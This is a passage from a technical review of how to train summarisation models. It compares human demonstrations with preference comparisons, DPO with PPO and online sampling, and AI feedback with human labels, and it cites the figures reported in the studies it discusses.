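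These totals cover only the time spent on the labels. They leave out training and checking the labellers, the researchers' time, and the computing for a reward model and reinforcement learning. Labellers also usually worked through a book's opening passages in order, so they knew the story so far when they reached each new passage. Both tasks would probably take longer with isolated passages.

### Less information, but more improvement

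This result is surprising because a comparison carries at most one bit of information. Three comparisons among three summaries carry at most $\log_2 6 \approx 2.6$ bits, because they amount to choosing one of six possible rankings. All 10,000 comparisons hold at most 10,000 bits, enough to store about 200 words of plain text.

A demonstration can hold far more information than a comparison. Each token is chosen from 50,257 options and can carry up to 15.6 bits, so a summary of the maximum 128 tokens could carry up to about 2,000 bits. The real figure is much lower because most words in a summary are fairly predictable, but the 10,000 extra demonstrations must still have contained many times as much information as the 10,000 comparisons that outperformed them.

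Much of that information is of little use to a model that has already been trained on 10,000 demonstrations. Wu and colleagues found that each further batch of demonstrations improved the model less than the one before. *Balancing the Budget* cites earlier work that found the same for imitation more generally. Improvement followed a power law, so each further gain took a much larger increase in data.

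Comparing summaries is therefore the better use of an hour if it helps more than the next hour of writing would, even if it helps less than the average hour of writing. The labellers' guidelines included conventions such as using the present tense, starting a new line when the scene changes and putting the reader's uncertainties in square brackets. A model can probably learn these from a few thousand examples, and after that further examples mostly repeat them. Why comparisons should keep helping for longer is a separate, theoretical question.

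### How good the policy has to be first

Wu and colleagues conclude that comparisons are more efficient once the policy "has passed a quality threshold". This is plausible because labellers compare summaries that the policy has written. If two summaries are bad in the same way, choosing between them doesn't show the policy how to avoid the fault.

Suppose a fraction $p$ of the policy's summaries attribute an event to the right character. Two random summaries of the passage then differ on this point with probability $2p(1-p)$. When only one summary in ten gets the character right, this is 18%, so most comparisons give no information about the mistake, whereas a demonstration names the right character however bad the policy is. When half the summaries are right, the probability rises to 50%. It falls back to 18% when nine in ten are right, but by then the policy rarely makes this mistake, and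 comparisons can be used to correct others.

The conventions in the guidelines, such as putting uncertain details in square brackets, are an even clearer case. If the policy never does this, labellers have no such summary to choose, but one demonstration is enough to introduce the idea.

*Balancing the Budget* tested how well pretrained models learn from preferences alone, without demonstrations. The smaller models improved little or not at all on any task, including summarisation. Models of 7 or 8 billion parameters improved at summarising Reddit posts, but only with a lot of data. On school mathematics, spending the first part of the budget, less than 10%, on demonstrations raised the final score by 15% to 20%. The pretrained model often gave its answer without any working, and the demonstrations taught it to reason in steps.

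In one case outside summarisation, demonstrations worked better than hundreds of comparisons. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (2024) introduces DITTO, a method for teaching a model one person's writing style from demonstrations. One of the researchers wrote some demonstrations and judged 500 pairs of outputs from a general-purpose model. Training on those pairs did not bring the model close to the demonstrated style, because the outputs were too different from it. Even when the pairs came from a model already trained on the demonstrations, matching DITTO took more than 500 comparisons.

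This result comes from one person and a task where the aim is to sound like that person, so it is weak evidence about how to produce good summaries for readers in general. But it fits the idea of a threshold. A general-purpose model can already write a decent summary, so its outputs give labellers useful choices, but there is no reason to expect it to write like one particular stranger.

### When reading takes most of the time

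The longer the text, the smaller the share of time a labeller saves by comparing summaries instead of writing one, unless they make several comparisons after one reading. A whole novel takes over 12 hours to read, and its summary takes about an hour to write. If comparing two summaries took five minutes, reading the novel and making one comparison would take only about 7% less time than reading it and writing a summary. A labeller who made three comparisons after one reading would finish all three in about the time needed to read the novel and write one summary.

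Breaking the book into parts saves more time, because it shortens the reading for both writing and comparing summaries. Wu and colleagues estimate that the time needed for 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons in the tree would have covered summaries of at most 2,000 whole books. Published study guides are no substitute, since collections of them typically cover only a few hundred well-known titles (one such dataset has 439). Labellers could write several summaries of each book they read, but the researchers found it hard to get summaries that really differed.

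OpenAI's announcement of the project, *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), gives this saving as a main reason for the tree. At the tree's higher levels, a demonstration took 10 to 15 minutes, as did a set of three comparisons, so the ratio of three comparisons to one demonstration held throughout the tree.

Comparisons can also be slow for other kinds of text. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), labellers compared pairs of long answers to deliberately difficult questions. A plain comparison took 419 seconds (about seven minutes), slightly longer than writing a demonstration took in the passage experiment.

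The researchers then also asked labellers to mark the parts of each answer that they liked and disliked. This took only 9% longer, 455 seconds in total, probably because anyone choosing carefully between two long answers has already noticed what they like and dislike. A language model rewrote the disliked parts, and each rewrite produced an extra pair for training. Each item yielded 10.4 pairs on average instead of one, or more than nine times as many per hour. Most of these pairs come from the same two answers and rely on a model's rewriting, so an hour of this labelling is presumably worth less than nine times as much as an hour of comparisons alone.

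### Later tests

The 2021 result comes from one laboratory, which tested two pairs of models, all the same size, on one kind of text. The error bars reflect variation in the evaluation labels, so they don't show how much the result would change if the researchers retrained the models. The labellers were all fluent in English and closely supervised. People who write poorly but can tell a good summary from a bad one would probably make comparisons look even better, while expert writers might narrow the gap.

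The closest later test, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023), used Reddit posts. Its 31 experienced labellers compared two model summaries of a post and also wrote an ideal summary of up to 48 tokens. People preferred these summaries to the posters' own 72% of the time, so the summaries available for imitation were much better than in 2020. A comparison took 61.5 seconds on average and writing a summary took 195.5, again a ratio of about three to one. These averages exclude tasks that took less than 20 seconds or more than seven minutes.

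The researchers fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 100, 1,000 or 5,000 of the new summaries. With 5,000, people preferred its output to the labellers' summaries 28.9% of the time. The researchers also trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on the comparisons and used it to pick the best of 64 summaries from another OpenAI model the same size as GPT-3. This did better than imitation with 100, 1,000 and 5,000 labels. At the average time per label, 5,000 comparisons take about 85 hours and 5,000 summaries about 270.

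This is weaker support for comparisons than it seems, because the methods had different starting points. The model that wrote the 64 candidates had already learned to follow instructions, and it won 22.5% of the time without any selection. Best-of-64 also takes a lot of compute to use, and the experiment didn't involve reinforcement learning.

Length may also explain some of the gain. In a separate test with rewritten summaries, the reward model's choice beat a random one 63% of the time, but choosing the longest summary did so 65% of the time. The reward model could have learned little more than that labellers prefer longer summaries, although the test doesn't establish what it learned.

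Scheurer and colleagues also had labellers describe the most important fault in a summary. A language model rewrote the summary to fix the fault, and GPT-3 learned to imitate the rewrites. With 5,000 labels, people preferred the resulting model's summaries to human ones 31.3% of the time. That is slightly more often than for a model trained to imitate human summaries, though the difference is within the margin of error. Describing a fault took 182.5 seconds, almost as long as writing a summary. The best result combined two kinds of label. When the reward model chose among 64 summaries from the model trained on rewrites, people preferred its choice to the human summary 50.8% of the time.

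*Balancing the Budget* tested many more ways of dividing a budget, using existing data. Its researchers trained models on 100 to 20,000 examples, with demonstrations making up all, three quarters, half, a quarter or none of them. The models learned from preferences through DPO, and GPT-4o compared their summaries with the Reddit references. Below 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. With larger budgets, performance generally improved as the share of preferences rose, as long as some demonstrations remained. For summaries, training on 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, worked about as well as training on 20,000, three quarters of them demonstrations.

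That fourfold difference probably overstates the advantage of comparisons on TL;DR. The demonstrations were again the posters' own summaries, while the comparisons came from OpenAI's 2020 project. Some of those comparisons include summaries by policies already trained on thousands of earlier human judgements, and the work of making those judgements isn't included in the budget.

Counting examples also assumes that demonstrations and comparisons cost the same. *Balancing the Budget* cites prices of $0.50 to $1.00 for a human demonstration and $0.67 for a human comparison, which make a demonstration between 0.75 and 1.5 times as expensive. This gap is much smaller than the threefold difference in time, but the prices come from different projects and tasks. The researchers also simulated demonstrations priced at between a fifth and ten times the price of comparisons, though only for mathematics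 and instruction following. Demonstrations were worth buying in quantity only when the budget was small or when they were much cheaper than comparisons.

A clinical study, *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, found a similar pattern with fewer than 5,000 training examples. Imitation alone was enough for simple classification, while adding DPO helped with summarisation and other complex tasks. The study didn't compare the two methods at equal cost.

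Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* that the exact split matters less than these results suggest. They used the same Reddit data and five splits, with budgets of 5,000 to 15,000 examples. On most of their four tasks, 55% to 75% of the range of possible splits came within 10% of the best score. In further tests, mainly on mathematics, this near-optimal range generally widened when demonstrations cost up to ten times as much as comparisons.

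But for summaries, their score was ROUGE-L, which can miss improvements that readers would notice. A 10% tolerance is also generous, since if the best split scored 0.30, anything above 0.27 would count as nearly as good. The finding is therefore weak evidence that labellers' time is equally well spent comparing summaries or writing them, but it suggests that a team needn't search for a perfect ratio. Wang and colleagues recommend trying the five splits on a small model and choosing the middle of the range that works. In their runs with models of up to 8 billion parameters, this gave the larger model a score within 5% of its best about 94% of the time.

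Training on a small number of demonstrations or comparisons can make a model worse at summarising. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen models got worse after imitating a small number of demonstrations and recovered only with more. Banerjee and colleagues saw a similar dip when they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on human comparisons, first by imitating the preferred summaries and then by DPO. Before this training, a language model acting as judge preferred the Qwen model's summaries to the references 41% of the time. This fell to 20% after 230 comparisons and reached 53% after 12,000. Getting back to the starting level took about 6,000 comparisons, or about $7,800 at the $1.30 per comparison that the researchers assume. The imitation stage may have caused the initial drop, since imitation alone had a similar effect in the other experiments.

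## Why would comparisons teach a model more than examples do?

In the book experiment, comparisons improved a summariser more than the same number of extra demonstrations, although each comparison holds far less information. Researchers have proposed three main explanations. A reward can favour summaries that are better than any demonstration, reinforcement learning trains a model on its own output, and judging a summary may be easier to learn than writing one. These explanations are compatible, but they predict different results if researchers change the training data or the length of the summaries.

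### The limits of copying people

A model that perfectly imitated human-written summaries would write careless ones as often as the people it learned from, but labellers comparing summaries can reward one that is better than any demonstration.

Real models imitate imperfectly, and the likelihood objective influences which errors they make. Suppose people write in two styles equally often, and a small model can't keep the styles separate. It could use both but produce a muddled mixture a fifth of the time, or it could write almost entirely in one style. The first option gives each style a probability of 40% instead of 50%, which raises the average loss per demonstration by $\log(0.5/0.4) = 0.22$ nats over perfect imitation. The second raises it by about 2.8 nats if the neglected style gets a probability of 0.1%. Imitation therefore favours the model that muddles a fifth of its summaries, while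 a reward model that scored muddled summaries low would favour the one that writes almost entirely in one style.

The quality of the demonstrations limits a model only once it imitates them well. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, trained imitation models on TL;DR and had GPT-4o compare their summaries with the references. The models won 26% of the time at 1.4 billion parameters and 31% at 2.8 billion, while a perfect imitator would win 50%. Imperfect imitation was probably a bigger problem for these models than poor summaries by Reddit users. OpenAI's 13-billion-parameter imitation model came much closer to 50%, with human judges preferring its summaries to the references 43% of the time.

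In the book experiment, the same trained labellers wrote the demonstrations and made the comparisons, and the comparisons still helped more, so poor demonstrations can't be the whole explanation.

### Mistakes that build up

When an imitation model continues its own text, its errors accumulate and the text gets worse, as Arora, El Asri and colleagues found in *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022). They also explain why perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts human text, doesn't capture this problem.

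This could be serious because the damage can grow faster than the length of the summary. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each token, and a mistake ruins that token and everything after it. On average, about 10 tokens would be ruined in a 48-token summary and about 35 in a 96-token summary, more than three times as many for twice the length. In the classical worst case, the damage grows with the square of the length.

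Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that imitation can avoid this. The logarithm of a summary's probability is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens, so training on next tokens also fits the distribution of whole summaries. If the model is capable of representing the people it imitates exactly, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$D^2 \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

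where $D$ is the Hellinger distance between the model's distribution of summaries and theirs, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the model could represent and $n$ is the number of demonstrations. The length of the summaries doesn't appear. If each summary gets one overall score between 0 and $R$, an early mistake can't cost more than $R$, however long the summary is. For an expert who always responds to a text in the same way, the average loss of quality is at most $4RD^2$. The guarantee is weaker for experts whose responses vary, as human summarisers' do, but it still doesn't depend on length.

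Foster and colleagues also considered interactive imitation, in which an expert shows the learner what to do at each step of the learner's own attempts. If a model uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do, no such method can improve on ordinary imitation for every problem. This is a strong argument against practising on one's own output being valuable in itself.

The theory held up in some of their experiments. On a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks didn't make the imitator noticeably worse relative to the expert. But when the task was to close a sequence of brackets in the right order, the imitator did worse on longer sequences. The researchers attribute this to the expert becoming more complicated.

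In these experiments the imitator had the same architecture as the expert, so it could represent the expert exactly. A language model can't do this for a crowd of Reddit users, and Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) found in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that the error can then grow with length again. If the best available model is at a squared distance of $\varepsilon^2$ from the people it imitates, next-token training can end up at a squared distance proportional to $\varepsilon^2 H$, where $H$ is the number of tokens. No objective that adds up separate losses for each token avoids this. A different kind of estimator could in principle, but the paper shows that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can stop the error growing with length for one simple class of models.

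Accumulating mistakes are therefore a weakness of imitation, mainly when the model is too limited for what it is copying. If they were the main reason feedback has an advantage, that advantage should shrink as models grow and can represent human writers better. The limited evidence from OpenAI's news and book experiments suggests that it grows instead.

### The puzzle of the reward model

A reward model trained on a fixed set of comparisons learns what labellers prefer only from those comparisons, and no labeller has read the new summaries it scores. Under the data processing inequality, processing data can lose information about its source but can't add any. In theory, then, training a reward model and sampling from the policy should have no advantage over training the policy directly on the comparisons, as DPO does. OpenAI's 2020 project collected new comparisons between rounds, but the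 same argument applies within each round.

Swamy and colleagues worked out when the two methods give exactly the same result. In the simplest case, training rewards the policy for varied output instead of penalising its distance from a starting model. Any policy can then serve as a reward model by scoring each summary with its own log-probability, $r_\pi(x,y)=\log\pi(y\mid x)$. Direct training looks for the policy that maximises

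$$\sum \log\sigma\big(r_\pi(x,y_{\text{preferred}})-r_\pi(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big).$$

The two-stage method maximises the same expression over reward models. If the reward models can represent exactly the same scoring functions as the policies, both searches have the same solution, so the best reward model is $\hat r(x,y)=\log\hat\pi(y\mid x)$, where $\hat\pi$ is the policy that direct training finds. Reinforcement learning then searches for the policy that gives each summary a probability proportional to $e^{\hat r(x,y)}$. Since $e^{\hat r(x,y)}$ equals $\hat\pi(y\mid x)$, the second stage returns the same policy as direct training.

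With a KL penalty, the two-stage method matches DPO in the same way if the policy can also represent the best possible solution. Both results assume perfect optimisation. They don't depend on the number of comparisons or the variety of summaries.

Swamy and colleagues also show that a policy gains nothing from its own samples unless something judges them. A training method called SPIN counts the human summary as preferred and the policy's own summary as rejected. In its simplest version, the average update is the same as in ordinary imitation. Pushing down the probabilities of all the policy's samples equally has no effect on average, because the probabilities must still add up to 1.

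### What fresh samples add

To test the theory, Swamy and colleagues compared ordinary DPO with online DPO on TL;DR. For online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the highest and lowest became a new pair to train on. Both methods used the same loss and settings. The reward model started from the same imitation model as the policy and learned from the same 92,900 human comparisons. GPT-4o judged the results on 600 posts, and the researchers repeated each training run with three random seeds. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives these win rates against the Reddit references:

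| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Imitation, then DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Imitation, then two passes of DPO | 52.2% | not reported |
| Imitation, then online DPO | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Imitation, then DPO, then online DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

About four fifths of the improvement from imitation to online DPO came from ordinary DPO, which uses no fresh samples, so most of the benefit from comparisons here doesn't depend on training the policy on its own output. The comparisons also added new data, including summaries better than the posters' own, so the methods weren't tested on equal data.

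Fresh samples added about six more points, contrary to the theory. Online DPO also improved the smaller policy already trained with DPO, from 49.7% to 59.3%, without any new human judgements. Extra training explains only a little of this gain, because a second pass of ordinary DPO reached just 52.2%.

The researchers checked several other explanations:

- If redundant samples simply made the problem easier to optimise, more of them should help. Nearly tripling the number of posts used for sampling raised the win rates by only about half a point.
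- DPO may be worse at keeping the policy near its starting point, because it never samples from the policy. But in earlier work, adding the missing penalty to DPO didn't close the whole gap.
- Separate reward models might simply make better use of varied data. The researchers therefore replaced the human comparisons with pairs sampled from the imitation model alone and labelled by GPT-4o. Online DPO still raised the DPO policy's win rate, from 56.8% to 65.2%.

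The last experiment also suggests that the source of the summaries in the pairs matters. When online DPO started from the imitation model, it reached 58.8%, only two points better than ordinary DPO. With the human comparisons, which contain summaries from many other models, the gap was more than six points. Part of the benefit of fresh samples may therefore come from training on the kind of summary the policy writes. GPT-4o both labelled the pairs and judged the results in this experiment, so the absolute win rates aren't comparable with those in the table.

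### A simple judge

Swamy and colleagues think the best explanation is that scoring summaries well takes a simpler function than writing them well. A reward model and a policy may be the same size, but neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, so the reward model learns a fairly simple scoring rule. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are best under some simple scoring rule, while DPO searches among all policies. Reinforcement learning adds no information about people's preferences, but it makes better use of a limited number of comparisons.

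A maze illustrates how a reward model's task differs from a policy's. To judge a route, a reward model only has to check that it reaches the exit without passing through a wall, while a policy has to choose the correct turn in every cell.

For summaries, the reward model scores only the finished text, while the policy has to choose every token with all possible endings in mind. In the simple case without a starting model, the best policy for a reward $r$ satisfies

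$$\log\pi(\text{next token}\mid x,\text{text so far}) = \log\sum_{\text{endings}} e^{r(x,y)} - \text{constant},$$

where the sum covers every complete summary that begins with the text so far followed by that token, and the constant is the same for all candidate tokens. The sum can be very complicated even when $r$ is simple. DPO has to learn this more complicated object directly from the comparisons.

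Several results fit this explanation. Separate reward models with 1.4 billion parameters assigned held-out human comparisons a likelihood of 0.593, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Policies serving as their own reward models reached 0.567 without a reference model and 0.526 with ordinary DPO. This agrees with Huang and colleagues' finding that DPO's implied scores are less accurate, and suggests that both the token-by-token form and the comparison with a starting model reduce accuracy. The more accurate models were also better at picking a summary from many samples.

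A reward model much smaller than the policy also picked summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better. This is probably the most direct evidence that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. But the researchers sampled the candidates at a very low temperature, which makes summaries of the same post similar and limits how much a better reward model can improve the choice.

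The researchers then tested two tasks where judging should be no easier than writing, so fresh samples should stop helping. In the first, the model summarised each post in two words. DPO reached a win rate of 21.9% and online DPO 23.2%. Measured as a difference in Bradley–Terry scores, this improvement is about a fifth as large as the one for full summaries. In the second, they replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, measured against a reference that the reward model couldn't see. Predicting this score well would require inferring the reference, and a model that could do that could also write it out. DPO scored 0.354 and online DPO 0.352. There was still room to improve, since another pass of ordinary DPO reached 0.358.

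Both results match the prediction, but neither rules out other explanations. The first could also be because a two-word summary is so short that mistakes can hardly accumulate. The ROUGE-L summaries were full length, so that can't explain the second result. But a reward model without access to the reference will probably predict the score badly, and training against a bad reward model wouldn't help whichever explanation is right.

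The hypothesis also predicts that the gap will disappear with enough comparisons, because the data alone would then determine the best policy. This hasn't happened on TL;DR. When Swamy and colleagues trained on smaller and smaller fractions of the dataset, the gap stayed roughly constant, which suggests that even the full dataset is far too small. The 2025 version of the paper reports a gap of 10 to 12 points. The six-point gap in the table comes from a later version. The final paper, presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, keeps the same explanation.

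Foster and colleagues give a theoretical example of the same effect. They constructed two-step problems in which the expert's first action follows a very complicated pattern but its value is easy to learn. An imitator needs more demonstrations as the pattern gets more complicated, while a learner that is told the value of its own actions needs only a few attempts, however complicated the pattern is. Adding the same values to the expert's demonstrations doesn't help, so the learner needs both the values and its own attempts. The researchers call such examples somewhat contrived, but the examples show that practice can be valuable even when the task is too short for mistakes to build up.

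### DPO against PPO

The first comparison between DPO and PPO, by Rafailov and colleagues in 2023, found that DPO did at least as well on TL;DR. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) still cites their work as evidence that PPO performs worse, but later comparisons have mostly favoured PPO. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) describes several studies from 2024 in which PPO generally did better, and notes that DPO does particularly badly when the preference comparisons it trains on lack variety.

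Experiments that compare PPO with DPO change several things at once. PPO uses a separate reward model and fresh samples, as *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) explains, and it also has a different loss. Tang and colleagues concluded in 2024 that fresh samples caused the difference in results, but Swamy and colleagues object that this doesn't explain how fresh samples help when their labels come from the original preference comparisons. Swamy and colleagues used DPO's loss throughout their own experiment, so the loss can't explain the six-point gap they found on TL;DR.

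Swamy and colleagues spent a lot of time tuning ordinary DPO, and it scored significantly higher than in earlier work. Some earlier studies may therefore have exaggerated its disadvantage.

The difference isn't always obvious from reading the summaries. Huang and colleagues print summaries of a post by a 22-year-old who has been with his girlfriend for five years and has fallen for a friend. The PPO model's summary mentions the five years, the new feelings and being "completely lost". The DPO model's summary leaves out the length of the relationship but mentions that the girlfriend made him tell her what was wrong. A 6.9-billion-parameter reward model scored the PPO summary 2.9 and the DPO summary 1.4, which implies that about 82% of labellers would prefer the PPO summary. This is only one post, and the score probably favours PPO because the reward model learned from the same comparisons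 as the one used to train the PPO model.

During PPO, the model writes new summaries in every round, but Swamy and colleagues sampled only once, before online DPO began. The six-point gap may therefore understate what continuous sampling can add. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) recommends a compromise similar to theirs, because sampling throughout training requires a person or reward model to judge new outputs repeatedly.

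### Imitating the model's own best summaries

Imitation can also use comparisons, as when developers fine-tune a model on its own best-of-n summaries. In Kirk and colleagues' tests, best-of-16 beat PPO on both Reddit posts and news articles, so a model that imitated the best-of-16 summaries perfectly would also beat PPO, without any reinforcement learning. Its win rate against the original model could be as high as 16/17, or 94%, if the reward model were the judge.

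These summaries should be easier to imitate than human ones, though perfect imitation is still unrealistic. The KL divergence of best-of-16 from the model that wrote the candidates is at most $\log 16 - 15/16 \approx 1.8$ nats, and the model could already write every summary it has to learn. The problem Rohatgi and colleagues describe, of imitating something the model can't represent, should therefore be much smaller.

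This suggests that the choice of what to imitate limits imitation more than the likelihood objective does. Best-of-n imitation still needs the reward model and the model's own samples, so it doesn't show that human demonstrations are as useful as comparisons. It also uses only the best summary from each group, while online DPO also learns from the worst.

### Evidence from other kinds of writing

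Much of the recent research on whether reinforcement learning beats imitation uses tasks whose answers a program can check. A widely cited 2025 study by Chu and colleagues, for example, used an arithmetic card game and a navigation task, and concluded that models trained by imitation tend to memorise their training data while those trained by reinforcement learning generalise. Such results don't necessarily carry over to summarisation. In tasks like these, and in mathematics and code, checking a new answer gives new information about whether it is right, but a reward model for summaries only extends judgements that people have already made.

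Translation is closer to summarisation because a text has many acceptable translations. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning consistently beat supervised fine-tuning on legal texts. It also describes an earlier general translation system, trained with reinforcement learning, that performed about as well as models trained by imitation and generalised better to languages it hadn't trained on.

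Imitation is still the dominant approach to open-ended writing such as stories, according to *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026). Reinforcement learning looks promising there but usually relies on a reward model or another language model to judge the text. *R2-Write* (2026) beat two systems based on imitation and two based on reinforcement learning by teaching a model to reflect on its drafts and revise them. Because the systems differ in their data as well as their training, this result is weak evidence of which method is better for writing.

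The claim that imitation generalises poorly is also disputed. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) found across several base models that ordinary supervised fine-tuning can generalise well under the right conditions. Its experiments covered only decision-making tasks, and it leaves open whether the same is true of creative writing.

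## Can a language model's judgements replace human ones?

Many researchers now use a language model such as GPT-4o to judge summarisers. A model can also replace human labellers in training, by making the comparisons that the reward model learns from. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. Anthropic used it in 2022 to help train a chat assistant, but did not compare it directly with human feedback. Lee, Phatale and colleagues made that comparison on TL;DR in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), using Google's PaLM 2 models.

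### From a prompt to a soft label

The judge's prompt contains instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, the post, two numbered summaries and a final line, "Preferred Summary=". Of the judge's probabilities for the next token, the program keeps only those of "1" and "2" and rescales them so that they add up to 1. If their log-probabilities are −0.9 and −1.3, the first summary gets

$$\frac{e^{-0.9}}{e^{-0.9}+e^{-1.3}} \approx 0.60.$$

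The result is a soft label, 60% for the first summary and 40% for the second, whereas a human choice counts as 100% for one of them. If $p$ is the first summary's share and $\Delta$ is its score minus the second's, the reward model's loss is

$$-p\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta).$$

For a single pair, the loss is lowest when $\sigma(\Delta)=p$, which for a 60% label means a reward gap of about 0.4. With a human choice, $p$ is 1 and a wider gap always lowers the loss. Soft labels therefore keep the reward model from scoring two summaries far apart when the language model only slightly prefers one.

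Judges also tend to favour a summary because of its position in the prompt. To counter this, Lee and colleagues ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. If the judge gives summary A 90% when it comes first and 30% when it comes second, the average is 60%. A judge that responded only to position would average 50% on every pair.

When shown each pair of summaries in both orders, the largest judge, PaLM 2 L, chose the same position both times on 18% of pairs, and the smallest, PaLM 2 XS, did so on 56%. In those cases the large model nearly always chose the summary shown first, and the small model the one shown second. Averaging over the two orders cancels the bias but gives these pairs weak labels, which probably helps explain why the large model matched human choices 78.0% of the time and the small one only 62.7%.

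The wording of the prompt mattered less. With a one-line instruction, the large judge matched human choices 76.1% of the time. Agreement rose to 78.0% when the prompt defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, and asked for an explanation before the choice. Adding eight worked examples lowered agreement from 77.4% to 69.8% when the judge gave no explanation.

### The test on TL;DR

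Lee and colleagues trained one reward model on the human choices in OpenAI's dataset of about 92,000 summary pairs, and another on PaLM 2 L's labels for the same pairs. They then used REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO, to train a policy against each reward model. Both policies started from a PaLM 2 XS model trained to imitate the posters' TL;DRs. People ranked the resulting summaries without knowing which model had produced each one.

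| Comparison | Win rate | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback against imitation | 71% | 59% |
| Human feedback against imitation | 73% | 61% |
| AI feedback against human feedback | 50% | 47% |
| AI feedback from the smallest judge against imitation | 68% | 59% |
| Direct scoring by the smallest judge against imitation | 74% | 65% |

The two kinds of feedback were about equally good. Correcting for length removed more than half of each policy's lead over imitation, but it affected both policies about equally because their summaries were similar in length (164 and 161 characters on average, compared with 132 for imitation). The raters judged about 2,000 sets of outputs across all the paper's tasks, so a difference of a few points could have gone undetected.

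In one example, a teenager has bought a used computer for 5,000 kroner and a monitor for about 2,000, and his mother wants him to return the computer. The human-feedback policy's summary gives both prices correctly. The AI-feedback policy's summary gives the computer's price as 7,000, but mentions that some of the money came from a card the family shares, which helps explain the row. The researchers suspected that human feedback led to more invented details and AI feedback to less fluent writing, but a blind test on 70 examples found no significant difference.

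They estimated that each label cost $0.06 from a model and $0.67 from a person. At those rates, labelling all 92,000 pairs would cost about $5,500 with a model or $62,000 with people. The model estimate covers two runs of GPT-4 at 2023 prices, although PaLM 2 did the labelling. The human estimate comes from Google's price list for human annotation. Neither includes the cost of setting up the model as a judge or training the human labellers.

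### How much human judgement was left

In this experiment, the model replaced people only in choosing between two summaries. The policies still began by imitating people, and OpenAI's pairs of summaries included some from policies already trained on human judgements. Lee and colleagues also used human choices to find the best prompt for the model that judged the summaries.

The judge was trained on human writing and on examples of instructions being followed, but not with reinforcement learning. Many later judges, including GPT-4o, were also trained on human preferences, so their feedback partly passes on judgements that someone else has already paid people to make.

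The 78% agreement looks impressive beside the 73% to 77% that OpenAI reported for its labellers and researchers. However, Lee and colleagues tested the judge only on pairs where the labeller had been confident, and people agree more often on those. Human mistakes also limit how high the figure can go. If a labeller picks the better summary with probability $a$ and the judge does so with probability $b$, independently, they agree with probability

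$$ab+(1-a)(1-b).$$

If labellers are right 83% of the time ($a = 0.83$), a plausible value for typical 2020 labels, even a perfect judge would match only 83% of human choices, and 78% agreement would mean the judge is right 92% of the time. If labellers are right 95% of the time on the confident pairs, the same 78% agreement would mean the judge is right only 81% of the time. So we can't tell from the agreement rate alone whether the judge is better or worse than a labeller.

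Agreement with human choices doesn't reliably predict the quality of the trained policy. People preferred the policy trained on labels from the best prompt 59% of the time over one trained on labels from the one-line prompt, yet the reward model behind the preferred policy was less accurate on held-out human choices (74.2% against 77.9%). The smallest judge's labels matched human choices much less often than the largest judge's, but the policy trained on them did nearly as well, perhaps because many of the smallest judge's mistakes were random and cancelled out.

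Lee and colleagues also tried using the smallest judge without a reward model. The judge rated each new summary from 1 to 10 during training, and the reward was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. People preferred the resulting summaries to those from the ordinary method with the same judge 60% of the time, or 56% after correcting for length. One likely reason is that the judge, unlike a reward model, doesn't go out of date as the policy changes. The disadvantage is that the judge has to run on every summary the policy writes.

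A large model could also write demonstrations instead of making comparisons. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) found that nearly all the gains from AI feedback in instruction following came from using a weaker model to write demonstrations than to judge responses. When GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations, imitation alone did better than the existing RLAIF systems. Lee and colleagues didn't train a policy to imitate PaLM 2 L's summaries, so their main result doesn't show that judging is the best use of a larger model. The smallest judge's success is harder to attribute to a stronger model, because that judge was no larger than the policy.

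### Mixing human and model labels

Simply combining human and AI labels hasn't helped much. When Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on both, the resulting policy beat imitation 71% of the time, not significantly different from the 74% for human labels alone. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, found that adding 110,000 labels from Gemini to 45,000 human ones for chatbot answers produced a reward model no better than one trained on the human labels alone.

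The mixture became the best option once the labels were given different weights. The method calculates how slightly increasing each training label's weight would change the reward model's error on a small, carefully chosen set of comparisons, then adjusts the weights accordingly. Human judgement is therefore still the standard, but a few thousand good comparisons can make a much larger set of cheap ones useful.

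Another approach is to send people only the pairs that the model probably got wrong. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label the TL;DR pairs and trained a reward model on its choices. They treated a label as suspect if the trained reward model disagreed with it. They reversed the labels with the strongest disagreement and used human labels for the next most doubtful ones. They then retrained the reward model, counting each human label four times, and repeated the process.

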